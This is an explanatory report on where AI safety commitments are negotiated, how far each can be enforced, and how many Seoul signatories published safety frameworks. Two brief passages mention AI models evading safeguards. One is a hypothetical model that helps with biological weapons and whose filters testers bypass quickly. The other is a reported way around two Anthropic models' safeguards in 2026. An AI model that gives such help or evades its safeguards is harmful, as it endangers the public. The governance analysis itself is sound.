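# International and national venues for AI safety commitments, and how far each can be enforced

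## What a safety commitment is and who can enforce it

In AI governance, a safety commitment is a promise about what a company will do to keep its most capable AI systems from causing severe harm. The company may promise to test a model before release, protect its files from theft, report accidents, or withhold a model if the tests go badly. Since 2023, companies and governments have adopted such commitments at world summits, in the G7 group of large industrial democracies, in the White House, in the European Union and in American state legislatures. A commitment's venue is the forum where people negotiate and adopt it. The venue affects, among other things, what happens to a company that breaks its promise, and in some venues the company need not face any consequence.

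The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Lawmakers need a more precise test, so they usually measure the computing power used in training. California sets its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, while the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 carries "systemic risk". Computing power is fairly easy to check, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted as part of a code of practice for AI companies, assumed that its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 providers and warned that the European threshold might capture hundreds of models within a few years.

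### One promise in three forms

In almost every venue, developers promise to publish a safety framework, a document in which they explain which risks they test for, which thresholds they set and what they will do when a model reaches them.

On 21 May 2024, the UK government announced at the AI Seoul Summit that 16 companies had agreed to a safety pledge. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, and called their undertakings "voluntary commitments". Because the companies are named and the deadline is public, anyone can see which of them missed it. A company that did so would have broken its promise, but it would not have broken any law.

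About seven months earlier, the G7 governments had put a similar promise into the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Its fifth action is to "develop, implement and disclose AI governance and risk management policies". The governments wrote the code as "voluntary guidance" for any organisation that chooses to endorse it, including universities. They set no deadline, softened the duty with "should", "where appropriate" and "where feasible", and left monitoring for later.

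A safety commitment can be required by statute, as in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. If it does not, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The legislators explained in the preamble that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

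A company could probably meet all three with much the same document. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has written a single template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), that draws on both the European code and the California statute. The company's position after it publishes the document would be different in each case.

A statute can demand less of a company than a voluntary pledge does. The Seoul companies committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The California statute has no such stopping rule. It lists ten topics that a company's framework must cover, including thresholds and mitigations, and requires the company to follow whatever it has written. The state therefore enforces rules that the company drafted, and those rules are only as demanding as the company made them.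 The company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The European code of practice falls somewhere in between, because signing it is optional but the duties in the EU's AI Act that it helps companies meet are mandatory. Signatories must give their full framework to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory unit for AI, within five business days of confirming it. They only have to publish a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code therefore gives the regulator more information than the Seoul commitments do, but may give the public less.

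### Binding and enforceable are different things

Lawyers call the Seoul pledge and the G7 code soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct but are not legally binding. Hard law is binding and includes statutes and treaties in force. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) sorts the main AI instruments in roughly this way, with the AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights among the binding texts and the G7 code among the voluntary ones.

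Enforceability is the degree to which an identified body can detect a breach, compel a remedy and penalize the party responsible. A norm can be binding and still be hard to enforce. The Council of Europe treaty may be an example, since Csernatoni describes it as legally binding but without a robust mechanism for reporting or enforcement. Conversely, a company can be taken to court over a voluntary statement if the statement was false and somebody relied on it.

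In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that soft law lets companies try out different ways of meeting a commitment and follow one approach across several legal systems. They worry that a company, after signing, can implement half of the promise, implement it in ways that nobody can verify, or do nothing new while the public assumes that the matter is in hand. There is no penalty for any of this, and often no monitoring.

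Technical standards can specify how to test an AI system and what records it must produce. Governments have to decide who must follow a standard, who inspects and what the penalty is for failure, because, as the trade publication Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out, a standard cannot settle these questions itself.

### Why a company cannot join a treaty

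An ordinary treaty does not bind companies, which limits its use as a remedy for weak soft law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main set of rules on treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, and a "party" as a state that has consented to the treaty and for which it is in force. The companion convention on treaties with international organisations, *1986 VCLTIO* (1986), extends these definitions to bodies whose members are governments, but not to companies.

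An AI company can make contracts with governments, and some of those matter a great deal, but they do not make it a party to a treaty. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar question in 1952, in a dispute over an oil concession that Iran had granted to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments. The court disagreed and ruled that it was a contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

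A treaty on frontier AI would therefore have to pass through several stages before it bound companies. States first negotiate and adopt a text. Each state then signs it and, if the treaty requires, ratifies it, which is how the state consents to be bound. Between signing and ratifying, a state's only duty is not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Once the treaty is in force, the state must perform it in good faith, and under the United Nations convention it cannot use its own domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. Finally, the state must turn its international obligation into a domestic duty for companies. In Britain that takes an act of Parliament. In the United States, courts can apply some treaties directly, but one that regulated AI developers would almost certainly need a statute from Congress.

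A safety treaty can fail to bind developers at any step from signature to national law. If a state ratifies a treaty that requires every frontier developer to submit to outside testing, but then passes no law to implement it, the other parties have a grievance against that state. Under the treaty, they have no grievance against the developer, which has broken no rule that applies to it. If the state never signs, they have no grievance against the state either. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, as Biometric Update notes, so a treaty without those two countries would reach few developers through their home governments. The remaining members could still regulate foreign companies that sell in their markets.

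### From promise to legal duty

A voluntary promise can gain legal force without a treaty in at least five ways, which differ in who can bring a case and what they must prove. To compare them, suppose that a developer listed on an American stock exchange publishes a safety framework promising that, before releasing any new model, it will test the model's ability to help with biological weapons. The developer then releases a model without the test, and nobody is hurt.

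The most direct way to enforce a safety promise is through a statute that refers to it. In California, the Attorney General would have to show that the company is a large frontier developer (one that has crossed the computing threshold and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year), that its framework contained the promise, and that it broke the promise. The Attorney General would not have to prove harm or intent. A separate ban on materially false or misleading statements exempts those that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

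Consumer-protection law applies to what a company tells the public. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, the agency must show that a representation, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It need not prove that the company meant to deceive. The agency has already enforced privacy policies as representations to the public, although many websites adopted them without any general federal duty to do so. In the imagined case, materiality would be hard to show, because the promise to test for biological weapons would have to be likely to affect which chatbot consumers chose. Perhaps it mattered to a hospital or a bank, but it is not obvious that an ordinary subscriber would have read it.

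European consumer law has a rule that fits codes of conduct more closely. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader misleads consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code and then breaks a commitment in it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and the breach must be likely to sway the average consumer's decision. Much of the G7 code would probably fail the first condition because of its "where appropriate" wording.

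Securities law protects investors, and a shareholder who sues under Rule 10b-5, the American anti-fraud rule, must prove a material misstatement or misleading omission, an intent to deceive or something close to it, a connection with buying or selling the shares, reliance on the statement, a financial loss, and that the misstatement caused the loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, does not have to prove reliance or loss. A shareholder would struggle in the imagined case because no disaster occurred, so the share price may never have moved. The company would also argue that it was speaking about the future and had said its plans might change. American law gives listed companies some protection for forecasts with proper warnings. The Seoul companies included such a warning in their pledge, which says that their approaches "may evolve in the future".

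Both of these routes punish a company for saying something false, so the easiest defence is to say less or to be vague. A government that relied on them alone would reward the developers whose frameworks say the least. This is a fairly strong reason for a statute that requires developers to publish a framework and lists what it must contain.

A procurement contract avoids the problem because the buyer writes the promise down. If a ministry makes pre-release testing a term of its purchase, it need only prove the term and the breach to seek damages or, if the breach is serious enough, end the contract. In the United States, a company can also owe three times the damages, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act. The government, or a private whistleblower on its behalf, must prove that the company knowingly made a false claim for payment, or a false statement to support one, and that the falsehood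 was material to the decision to pay. However, procurement binds only companies that want the contract. A federal contract can also limit state safety law, since the California statute does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

The last route is to make compliance a condition of market access, so that a developer that wants to sell in a territory must accept its rules, wherever it is based. The AI Act works this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may follow the code or show by other means that they comply with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. To fine a developer, it must find that the company infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, but it does not need to find that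 a customer was deceived or a shareholder lost money.

### Six questions for every venue

The same six questions apply to every commitment from here on, whatever its legal form.

1. How long did agreement take? The clock should run to the day on which somebody can enforce the text, where that day exists. The European code took nine months to draft, but the Commission's enforcement powers arrived more than a year after publication.
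2. Who signed? The Seoul signatories included a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, and an institute from the United Arab Emirates, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further names by February 2025. A statute needs no signatures from companies, but it stops at the edge of the legislature's jurisdiction.
3. How precise is the duty? When Wang and colleagues tried to score companies on eight promises to the White House, they first had to break the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, because the original wording gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough.
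4. Who monitors? It may be a regulator with a right to see documents, or outside researchers who have only what the company chooses to publish, or nobody.
5. What sanction follows a breach? The size matters as well as the existence. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of the lowest annual revenue that brings a developer under the duty.
6. To whom does the enforcer answer? California's Attorney General is an elected official and must persuade a court. The Commission's decisions are open to challenge before the EU's courts.

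The sixth question matters because enforcement can be swift and hard to contest, even though the usual complaint about AI commitments is that nobody enforces them. In June 2026 the United States government directed Anthropic, an American frontier developer, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. No summit pledge has had an effect that quickly. According to Biometric Update, it remained unclear what evidence the government had for the restriction and how anyone could have it reviewed.

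## How global initiatives gain authority and bypass national institutions

A summit declaration creates no legal duty, but within months ministers, journalists and companies may treat it as the accepted standard. Its authority comes from the leaders who convened the summit, the experts who endorsed its concerns, the signatories and the later documents that cite it. No parliament has to vote on any of this, so a government can help build an international standard before its own legislature has debated the subject.

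### Where the authority comes from

Heads of government can make other governments deal with a subject by inviting them to a meeting about it. Leaders who accept need a position, which their officials prepare, and none of them wants to leave without an agreed text. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The host also has considerable control over the agenda. Four months before France's summit of February 2025, Csernatoni noticed that the organisers were playing down safety in favour of economic growth. She thinks summits are well placed to bring the right people together, but that hosting one has become almost a fashion.

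Scientists give global initiatives a different kind of credibility. The governments at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the science of AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. His group published the full version in January 2025 and deliberately recommended no policies. A minister can therefore cite it as evidence that a risk is real, but not as evidence that a voluntary pledge is the right response. Whether companies should answer to a summit, a regulator or a court is a political question on which computer scientists have no special authority.

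Experts also influence which questions lawmakers ask. Michael Veale, who teaches law at University College London, told Hendrix (2023) in *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the many AI ethics statements had almost entirely left out power and competition, including who profits from AI. In his view, much of the regulation that followed, such as the draft EU AI Act, had the same gap.

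Governments often justify an international initiative by arguing that a global risk needs a global answer. They do have good reason to coordinate if a dangerous model can cause harm in any country and each government fears that strict rules will drive developers elsewhere. But this does not mean that the international text has to come first, or that a national law would be useless without it. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so those two countries' legislatures could already regulate most of them. Veale doubted that an international agency modelled on nuclear inspection could ever be detailed enough to address how AI changes ordinary organisations.

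A published list of signatories puts pressure on anyone missing from it. A large developer that doesn't sign has to explain itself to journalists and customers, while signing a voluntary text is easy. The list therefore tends to grow, and supporters can cite its length as proof of consensus. That proof is weak, because a signature that is easy to give tells us little about what the signatory would do if compliance became burdensome. Robert Gorwa, a researcher on global regulation, told Hendrix about a related problem that the researcher Marie-Therese Png calls the "paradox of participation". Organisers may invite countries from the Global South to take part but keep control of the process themselves.

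Citation is the slowest way for a text to gain authority. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) give several examples from outside AI in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*. Declarations on the Baltic Sea in 1988 and 1992 prepared the way for a binding convention on its marine environment. Investment tribunals use non-binding rules to fill gaps in treaties. In 2015, the United Nations Security Council incorporated the non-binding Iran nuclear deal into a resolution. Interpretations of existing law can gain authority in a similar way. Guzman and Meyer (2010) observe in *International Soft Law* that when an international tribunal interprets a rule, its reading affects every state subject to that rule, including states that never consented to the reading.

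This process is already visible in AI. The Paris Call, one of the more recent texts, cites earlier ones, and California's legislators referred to voluntary frameworks when they wrote a statute requiring such frameworks. By the time a parliament considers a binding rule, several rounds of negotiators may have repeated the same wording, so that objecting to it sounds like trying to reopen a settled matter.

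### Moving the decision elsewhere

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, is the standard account of venue shopping, which means moving an issue to the forum most likely to produce the outcome one wants. One of their main cases was nuclear power. For years a federal agency friendly to the industry and a single congressional committee controlled the subject. Opponents made no progress until they took the issue to the courts, other committees and state regulators, where different people made the decisions and different arguments counted.

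Gorwa warned that global frameworks may interact with national plans for regulation and even forestall them, because they let an industry tell lawmakers that the matter is already being dealt with. Governments and campaigners also choose their forums. Britain decided to seek a global agreement before a domestic law, and American safety campaigners who made little progress in Congress turned to state legislatures. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects both governments and companies to behave strategically, and thinks harmonisation is most likely among clubs of countries with similar interests. Venue shopping is therefore not in itself evidence of bad faith. Showing that a government went abroad to avoid its parliament would require some sign that it expected to lose there.

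Robert Putnam's article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with foreign governments at one level and with domestic groups at the other. Each country has a "win-set", the range of agreements that its domestic constituents would accept. A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

Suppose that two countries negotiate how many days of outside testing a developer must allow before it releases a model. The first country's legislature will accept up to 30 days, and the second's insists on at least 20. A treaty that both legislatures must approve can require between 20 and 30 days. If the text is non-binding and needs no vote, the first country's president can agree to 45 days. But the president still cannot make companies comply without a statute, which the legislature will not pass. The non-binding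 form makes the agreement easier to sign but not easier to carry out. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a government wants to keep its word but cannot.

Leaders can also use international commitments to win an argument at home. Putnam's opening example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where President Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to the world level. Some of his officials already wanted this, but Congress had resisted it. The promise to foreign leaders gave those officials a new argument.

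When a government presents such a promise as an external obligation, critics call this policy laundering. Ian Hosein, a British privacy researcher, developed the idea in the early 2000s in work on surveillance law. A government pushes for a rule in an international body, where few voters or legislators are watching, and then tells its parliament that it must adopt the rule to comply. Campaigners gave biometric passports as an example. The United Nations' civil aviation agency adopted a standard for them in 2003, and British ministers later cited international requirements in support of a national identity scheme, although the agency had made only a facial image compulsory. The charge is fair only if the government helped to create the requirement it later cited, or exaggerated what the requirement covered.

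Joost Pauwelyn, Ramses Wessel and Jan Wouters offer a more neutral description in *Informal International Lawmaking* (2012). They say cooperation between public authorities can be informal in its output (a declaration instead of a treaty), its process (a loose club instead of an international organisation) or its actors (regulators or companies instead of diplomats). The Seoul commitments were informal in all three respects. According to *Collective Decision Making in International Governance*, some lawyers worry that accepting non-binding instruments will weaken the influence of traditional international law.

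### Why the United States Congress does not vote

The American constitution lets the president make a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents now rarely seek that consent. Bradley and colleagues report that Bill Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and Barack Obama's about five. John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, told a House committee in 2015 that getting a treaty through the Senate had become "physically impossible". Presidents can also make binding "executive agreements" without the Senate, but only with authority from a statute, an earlier treaty or their own constitutional powers.

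The US executive branch claims that it can make non-binding agreements on practically any topic without approval. The Constitution does not mention such agreements, and neither the Supreme Court nor the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has ruled on them. Bradley and colleagues think the best explanation for this claimed authority is that the president runs American diplomacy and can therefore tell other governments what the United States intends to do. On this view, a non-binding agreement is an elaborate version of an ordinary diplomatic message. Either side can abandon it without breaking international law, so it creates no legal obligation for the Senate to approve.

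Whether an international commitment is binding can depend on a single verb. For non-binding texts, the State Department advises negotiators to write "should" or "intend to" and to avoid "shall" and "agree". An official at the Federal Trade Commission described the department's review of such texts as an exchange of emails, sometimes with a request to change one of these verbs. The Paris Agreement on climate change is mostly binding, but its drafters kept the emissions targets non-binding by using "should".

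A president can make a non-binding international agreement without Congress's approval, but gains no new domestic powers from it. The agreement does not have the status of federal law and cannot by itself require a company to do anything. Obama's administration therefore used powers that Congress had granted years earlier, waiving sanctions to carry out the Iran deal and issuing emissions rules to meet its climate pledge. Neither step required Congress to vote in favour. Majorities in both houses voted against the Iran deal but failed to stop it.

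In *Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the foreign policy expressed in a binding executive agreement displaced a California insurance law. Bradley and colleagues also mention that a court could conceivably extend this reasoning to a non-binding agreement, although none has done so in the cases they discuss. Such a ruling could matter to states that regulate AI.

### What Congress has to learn afterwards

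Until September 2023 the executive branch did not have to tell Congress about non-binding agreements. Bradley and colleagues had to send freedom-of-information requests to more than twenty agencies, and sue three departments, to help assemble their collection of over three thousand such agreements. In December 2022 Congress amended the Case-Zablocki Act, a 1972 law on reporting binding agreements, to cover some non-binding ones.

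According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the secretary of state must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of every "qualifying non-binding instrument" each month, covering those concluded in the previous month, along with the legal authority for each. The State Department must publish most of these texts within 120 days after they take effect. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing. Under the State Department's implementing rule (2023), officials consider, among other things, whether the commitments would require changes to American law. Instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence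 agencies are exempt.

The other party must be a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity. A declaration from an AI summit would probably qualify if it was important enough. A pledge by American companies to the White House would probably not qualify, because it has no foreign party, so Congress would have no right under this law to receive it.

The duty to state the legal authority for non-binding instruments has produced little information. For every such instrument published through July 2026, including a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI, the State Department relied on the same general claim that the president may represent the nation in foreign affairs.

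The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *International Commitments* (2026) that the State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported nearly a third of them late and missed the publication deadline about half the time. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, adds that 88 of the 311 were non-binding, and that the department seems to have reported these more promptly than the binding ones. Hollis, who worked in the department's treaty office, thinks the basic problem is incentives, since officials build careers by negotiating agreements and gain nothing by reporting them. Congress has twice responded to late reports by withholding money. In August 2026 a federal judge allowed most of a lawsuit over missing and late publications to proceed,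 so outsiders may also be able to enforce the duty to publish.

Even perfect reporting would not give Congress a say beforehand, because the monthly report covers texts that the executive has already concluded. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee described the reporting law as a starting point that does not replace consultation, and the Cato Institute (2026) objects that transparency is not the same as consent. Congress can hold a hearing, withhold funding or pass a contrary law, but only after American negotiators have made commitments to other governments.

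### The Basel accords from start to finish

Banking regulators have worked through informal agreements for fifty years, and their experience shows how these agreements can end up in national law. In 1974 the West German bank Herstatt failed and disrupted the currency markets. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich economies, responded by creating a committee of banking supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, without signing a treaty. The Basel Committee says its conclusions were never intended to have legal force, and that it expects national authorities to implement them through statutes or other means.

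In the early 1980s a debt crisis in Latin America made the supervisors worry that large international banks had too little capital, meaning money from shareholders and similar sources that can absorb losses. A country that raised its requirements alone would have put its own banks at a disadvantage. According to its own history, the committee published a draft in December 1987, and after receiving comments, the governors approved the first accord in July 1988. It called on banks to hold capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

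To apply the rule, a bank multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its risk and adds up the results. Under the 1988 accord the weight was zero for the bonds of most rich governments, 50 percent for home mortgages and 100 percent for business loans. A bank with $100 million of each had risk-weighted assets of $150 million and needed $12 million of capital.

In 1989, American regulators finalised rules to implement the Basel accord, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. Nearly every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted the framework, including many with no seat on the Basel Committee.

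The second accord, Basel II, took much longer. The Basel Committee proposed it in 1999 and published it in 2004, and American regulators issued their rules in 2007. *The Domestic Implementation of International Regulations* (Feldman, 2013) examines how those rules came about. Parajon Skinner (2023), in testimony to a House committee, described the legal steps that any Basel standard must pass before it binds American banks. Together, these sources show fairly clearly what the regulators could and could not avoid.

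| Domestic step | What happened with Basel II in the United States |
|---|---|
| Congress orders the negotiation | No. Feldman traces the initiative to a few Federal Reserve officials. |
| The Senate or Congress approves the agreement | No. |
| Regulators publish a draft rule | Yes. |
| The public comments on the draft | Yes. Regulators received hundreds of comments over several years. |
| Courts can review the final rule | Yes. Regulators must give reasons and stay within their legal powers. |

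Some scholars think that domestic rulemaking is a formality once regulators have reached an international agreement. The law professor David Zaring compared it to a train following an engine, because the agreement has already fixed its course. Regulators have a motive to ignore public comments, since they lose credibility with their foreign colleagues if they fail to deliver. Feldman nevertheless found that American agencies did not adopt either of the first two accords exactly as negotiated. He still thinks that international agreements sometimes influence the outcome illegitimately, and he wants courts to examine such rules more closely. That could be difficult because American rulemaking law exempts "foreign affairs" functions from public comment, and courts have disagreed about whether the exemption covers internationally negotiated rules.

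A more recent episode supports Feldman's main finding. In July 2023 American regulators proposed rules to complete Basel III, the accord that followed the financial crisis. Banks fought the proposal hard. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, announced changes that would cut the planned capital increase for the largest banks from about 19 percent to 9 percent. The comment process clearly had some effect, though the banks that the rules were meant to restrain used it most effectively.

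AI summits lack the domestic rulemaking stage that followed Basel. American banking regulators already had legal power over banks when they went to Basel, so they could implement what they agreed there through a domestic procedure with drafts, comments and judicial review. No American agency had comparable power over frontier developers when officials went to Bletchley and Seoul. A summit text could therefore avoid both Senate approval and agency rulemaking. Anyone who defends AI pledges by citing Basel has to explain what replaces that rulemaking.

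### Who answers for the text

There is a reasonable democratic case for informal agreements. Presidents and prime ministers hold office through elections or the support of an elected parliament, and foreign policy is part of their job. A non-binding text also leaves legislators freer than a treaty would. After a summit, Congress could pass an AI law with quite different rules, and the United States would break no international obligation. If the Senate will not approve treaties, the practical alternative to an informal agreement may be no agreement. Some problems also need more than one state to solve them, as the banking supervisors found when each feared that higher capital requirements would hurt its own banks.

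Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, accepted that the Basel Committee looks like the closed club that critics complain about, but argued that its process contains a structure of administrative law that could be a model for more accountable international lawmaking. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, notes that central institutions may also make participation simpler. A small charity may find it easier to follow one international forum than thirty national ones, if the forum admits it.

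Critics reply that elections are an imprecise way to hold leaders responsible for declarations that few voters have heard of. Members of the Basel Committee do not face elections. *The Basel Committee and Global Governance* (2024) argues that the committee's structure may once have suited the Group of Ten, but lacks accountability and political legitimacy now that its standards have global reach and are increasingly obligatory.

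To assess the objection, we can ask who was consulted, who can amend the text and who can lose office over it. The Basel Committee consulted banks, supervisors and central banks extensively on Basel II, but citizens of countries without a seat had much less influence over rules that their governments later adopted. A national legislature can depart from the standard at home, but only the committee can change it for everyone. The committee acknowledges in its own history that banks entered the financial crisis with too much debt and too few liquid assets, and that Basel II needed fundamental strengthening even before Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Yet voters could not remove the committee, and each legislature could question only its own country's officials.

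An AI summit does somewhat better on the last point, because voters can remove a head of government, but it probably does worse on the others. The host decides whom to consult, and no standing body is responsible for amending the text, so the next host can revise it or drop it. Legislators are legally free to step in, but a government can tell them that it has already settled the matter with its allies. How often pledges displace laws in practice is an empirical question.

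One partial remedy is to consult the public before negotiations rather than after. The ABA Banking Journal (2023), published by the American Bankers Association, proposed that regulators be required to publish the scope of a new international standard and take comments before talks begin. Bankers have an obvious interest in an extra chance to resist stricter rules, but the idea does not depend on their motives. Congress already requires something similar for the Codex Alimentarius, a set of non-binding international food standards. The Food and Drug Administration must notify the public of American negotiating objectives and take comments on them. The same requirement for AI summits would somewhat delay the government and reduce its secrecy, but it would let people outside the negotiations object while the wording could still change.

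## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and whether companies kept them

In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, governments recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They also recognised that the companies building these models had a particularly strong responsibility for their safety. The governments agreed to study the risks together, develop policies at home and meet again. They did not say which tests a model had to pass or what a company had to publish.

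Some companies had already started writing such rules for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, developed with METR. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the general structure as an if-then commitment: if a model can do some dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place. People who disagree about whether the danger is close can still agree on what to do if it arrives. OpenAI published its own version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

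The Seoul pledge drew on these three documents, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Britain and South Korea co-chaired the summit. China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the governments' declaration in Seoul, though a Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), joined the company pledge.

Sixteen companies signed the commitments on 21 May 2024. The Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax and the American companies Magic and Nvidia joined later. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the pledge in a comment quoted by Tech Monitor, but said it would obviously need other regulatory measures alongside it.

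### What the companies signed

The text has eight numbered paragraphs. In the first, a company promises to assess the risks of its frontier models before it deploys them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. In the second, it promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to monitor how close its models are to them, and to explain how it chose them. The third covers the protections that will keep risks within those thresholds.

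The fourth commitment is the hardest, because a company must write down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and "in the extreme" it must not develop or deploy the model if it cannot keep the risk below that threshold. Suppose a company has decided it would be intolerable for a model to give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model does this. The company adds filters, but its testers get around them in an afternoon. If it cannot find better protection, it has promised to give up the model, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

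However, the company controls every step that leads to this point. It sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether the filters are good enough. According to the copy held by AGORA, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the text does not specify who should do it. The remaining paragraphs cover investment in safety, internal responsibilities and public transparency. In the last one, companies promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsiders are involved.

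The companies' thresholds were supposed to align with any relevant international agreements their home governments had joined. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers announced that countries would develop shared risk thresholds and discuss proposals before the French summit. That summit produced none, so each company had only its own thresholds.

### Who published a framework, and when

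The deadline for publishing a safety framework was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published something by then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done so before they signed, and the South Korean company Naver followed in June 2024. The other six of the ten (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) published in the last eight days before the deadline. xAI published only a draft in time and did not release a final version until August 2025. A public deadline can evidently get companies to publish even without a penalty for missing it.

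Among the later signatories, Magic published its policy in July 2024, while Nvidia seems to have been slightly late. An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, includes xAI's draft but lists Nvidia among the companies that had not published a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve policies in March 2025. The total was still twelve in December, so the companies that had not published within a few weeks of the deadline still had not done so nine months later.

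Six signatories had no framework in METR's later list: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR puts IBM and Samsung in a separate category. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones, but neither document is the framework for severe risks that the companies had promised.

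Most of the disagreement about the totals comes from how each source treats IBM and Samsung. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 signatories failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese ones. They rely on METR's list and add IBM and Samsung to the six. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, announced shortly after the deadline that ten of the 16 original signatories had left at least one component of the pledge unfulfilled. This figure is easy to confuse with the number of original signatories that had published by the deadline, which was also ten. Meta and xAI are in both groups because they published frameworks that the watchdog considered incomplete.

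| Count | Companies covered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | The 16 original signatories | Did the company fulfil every component? | 10 did not |
| METR, December 2025 | All 20 signatories | Has it published a framework for severe risks? | 12 had, 6 had not, 2 had published something else |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | All 20 signatories | The same | 8 had not |
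| Future of Life Institute, June 2026 | 7 signatories among 9 leading developers | The same | 5 had, 2 had not |

The last row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Z.ai and Mistral still had no published framework by then, almost 16 months after the deadline. METR's December 2025 count appears to be the most recent to cover all 20 companies. On the best available evidence, then, twelve companies published a framework and eight did not, and at least two of those eight still had not done so by mid-2026.

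Some of the eight have a partial excuse. The pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and IBM or Samsung could say they do not build any. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. The text does not exempt companies without frontier models from publishing a framework, but the omission matters less in their case.

This excuse is much weaker for Mistral and Z.ai, which both build large general-purpose models. When Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported Mistral's failing grade in the index, the company replied that the grading penalised open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but the Seoul pledge has no exception for open models. A developer cannot recall a model once users have downloaded it, so it arguably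 has more reason to set its thresholds in advance.

Mistral has signed the European code of practice, so the European regulator may be entitled to a framework that the public has never seen. Z.ai's chief executive signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, but the company has not published the thresholds it promised for its current models.

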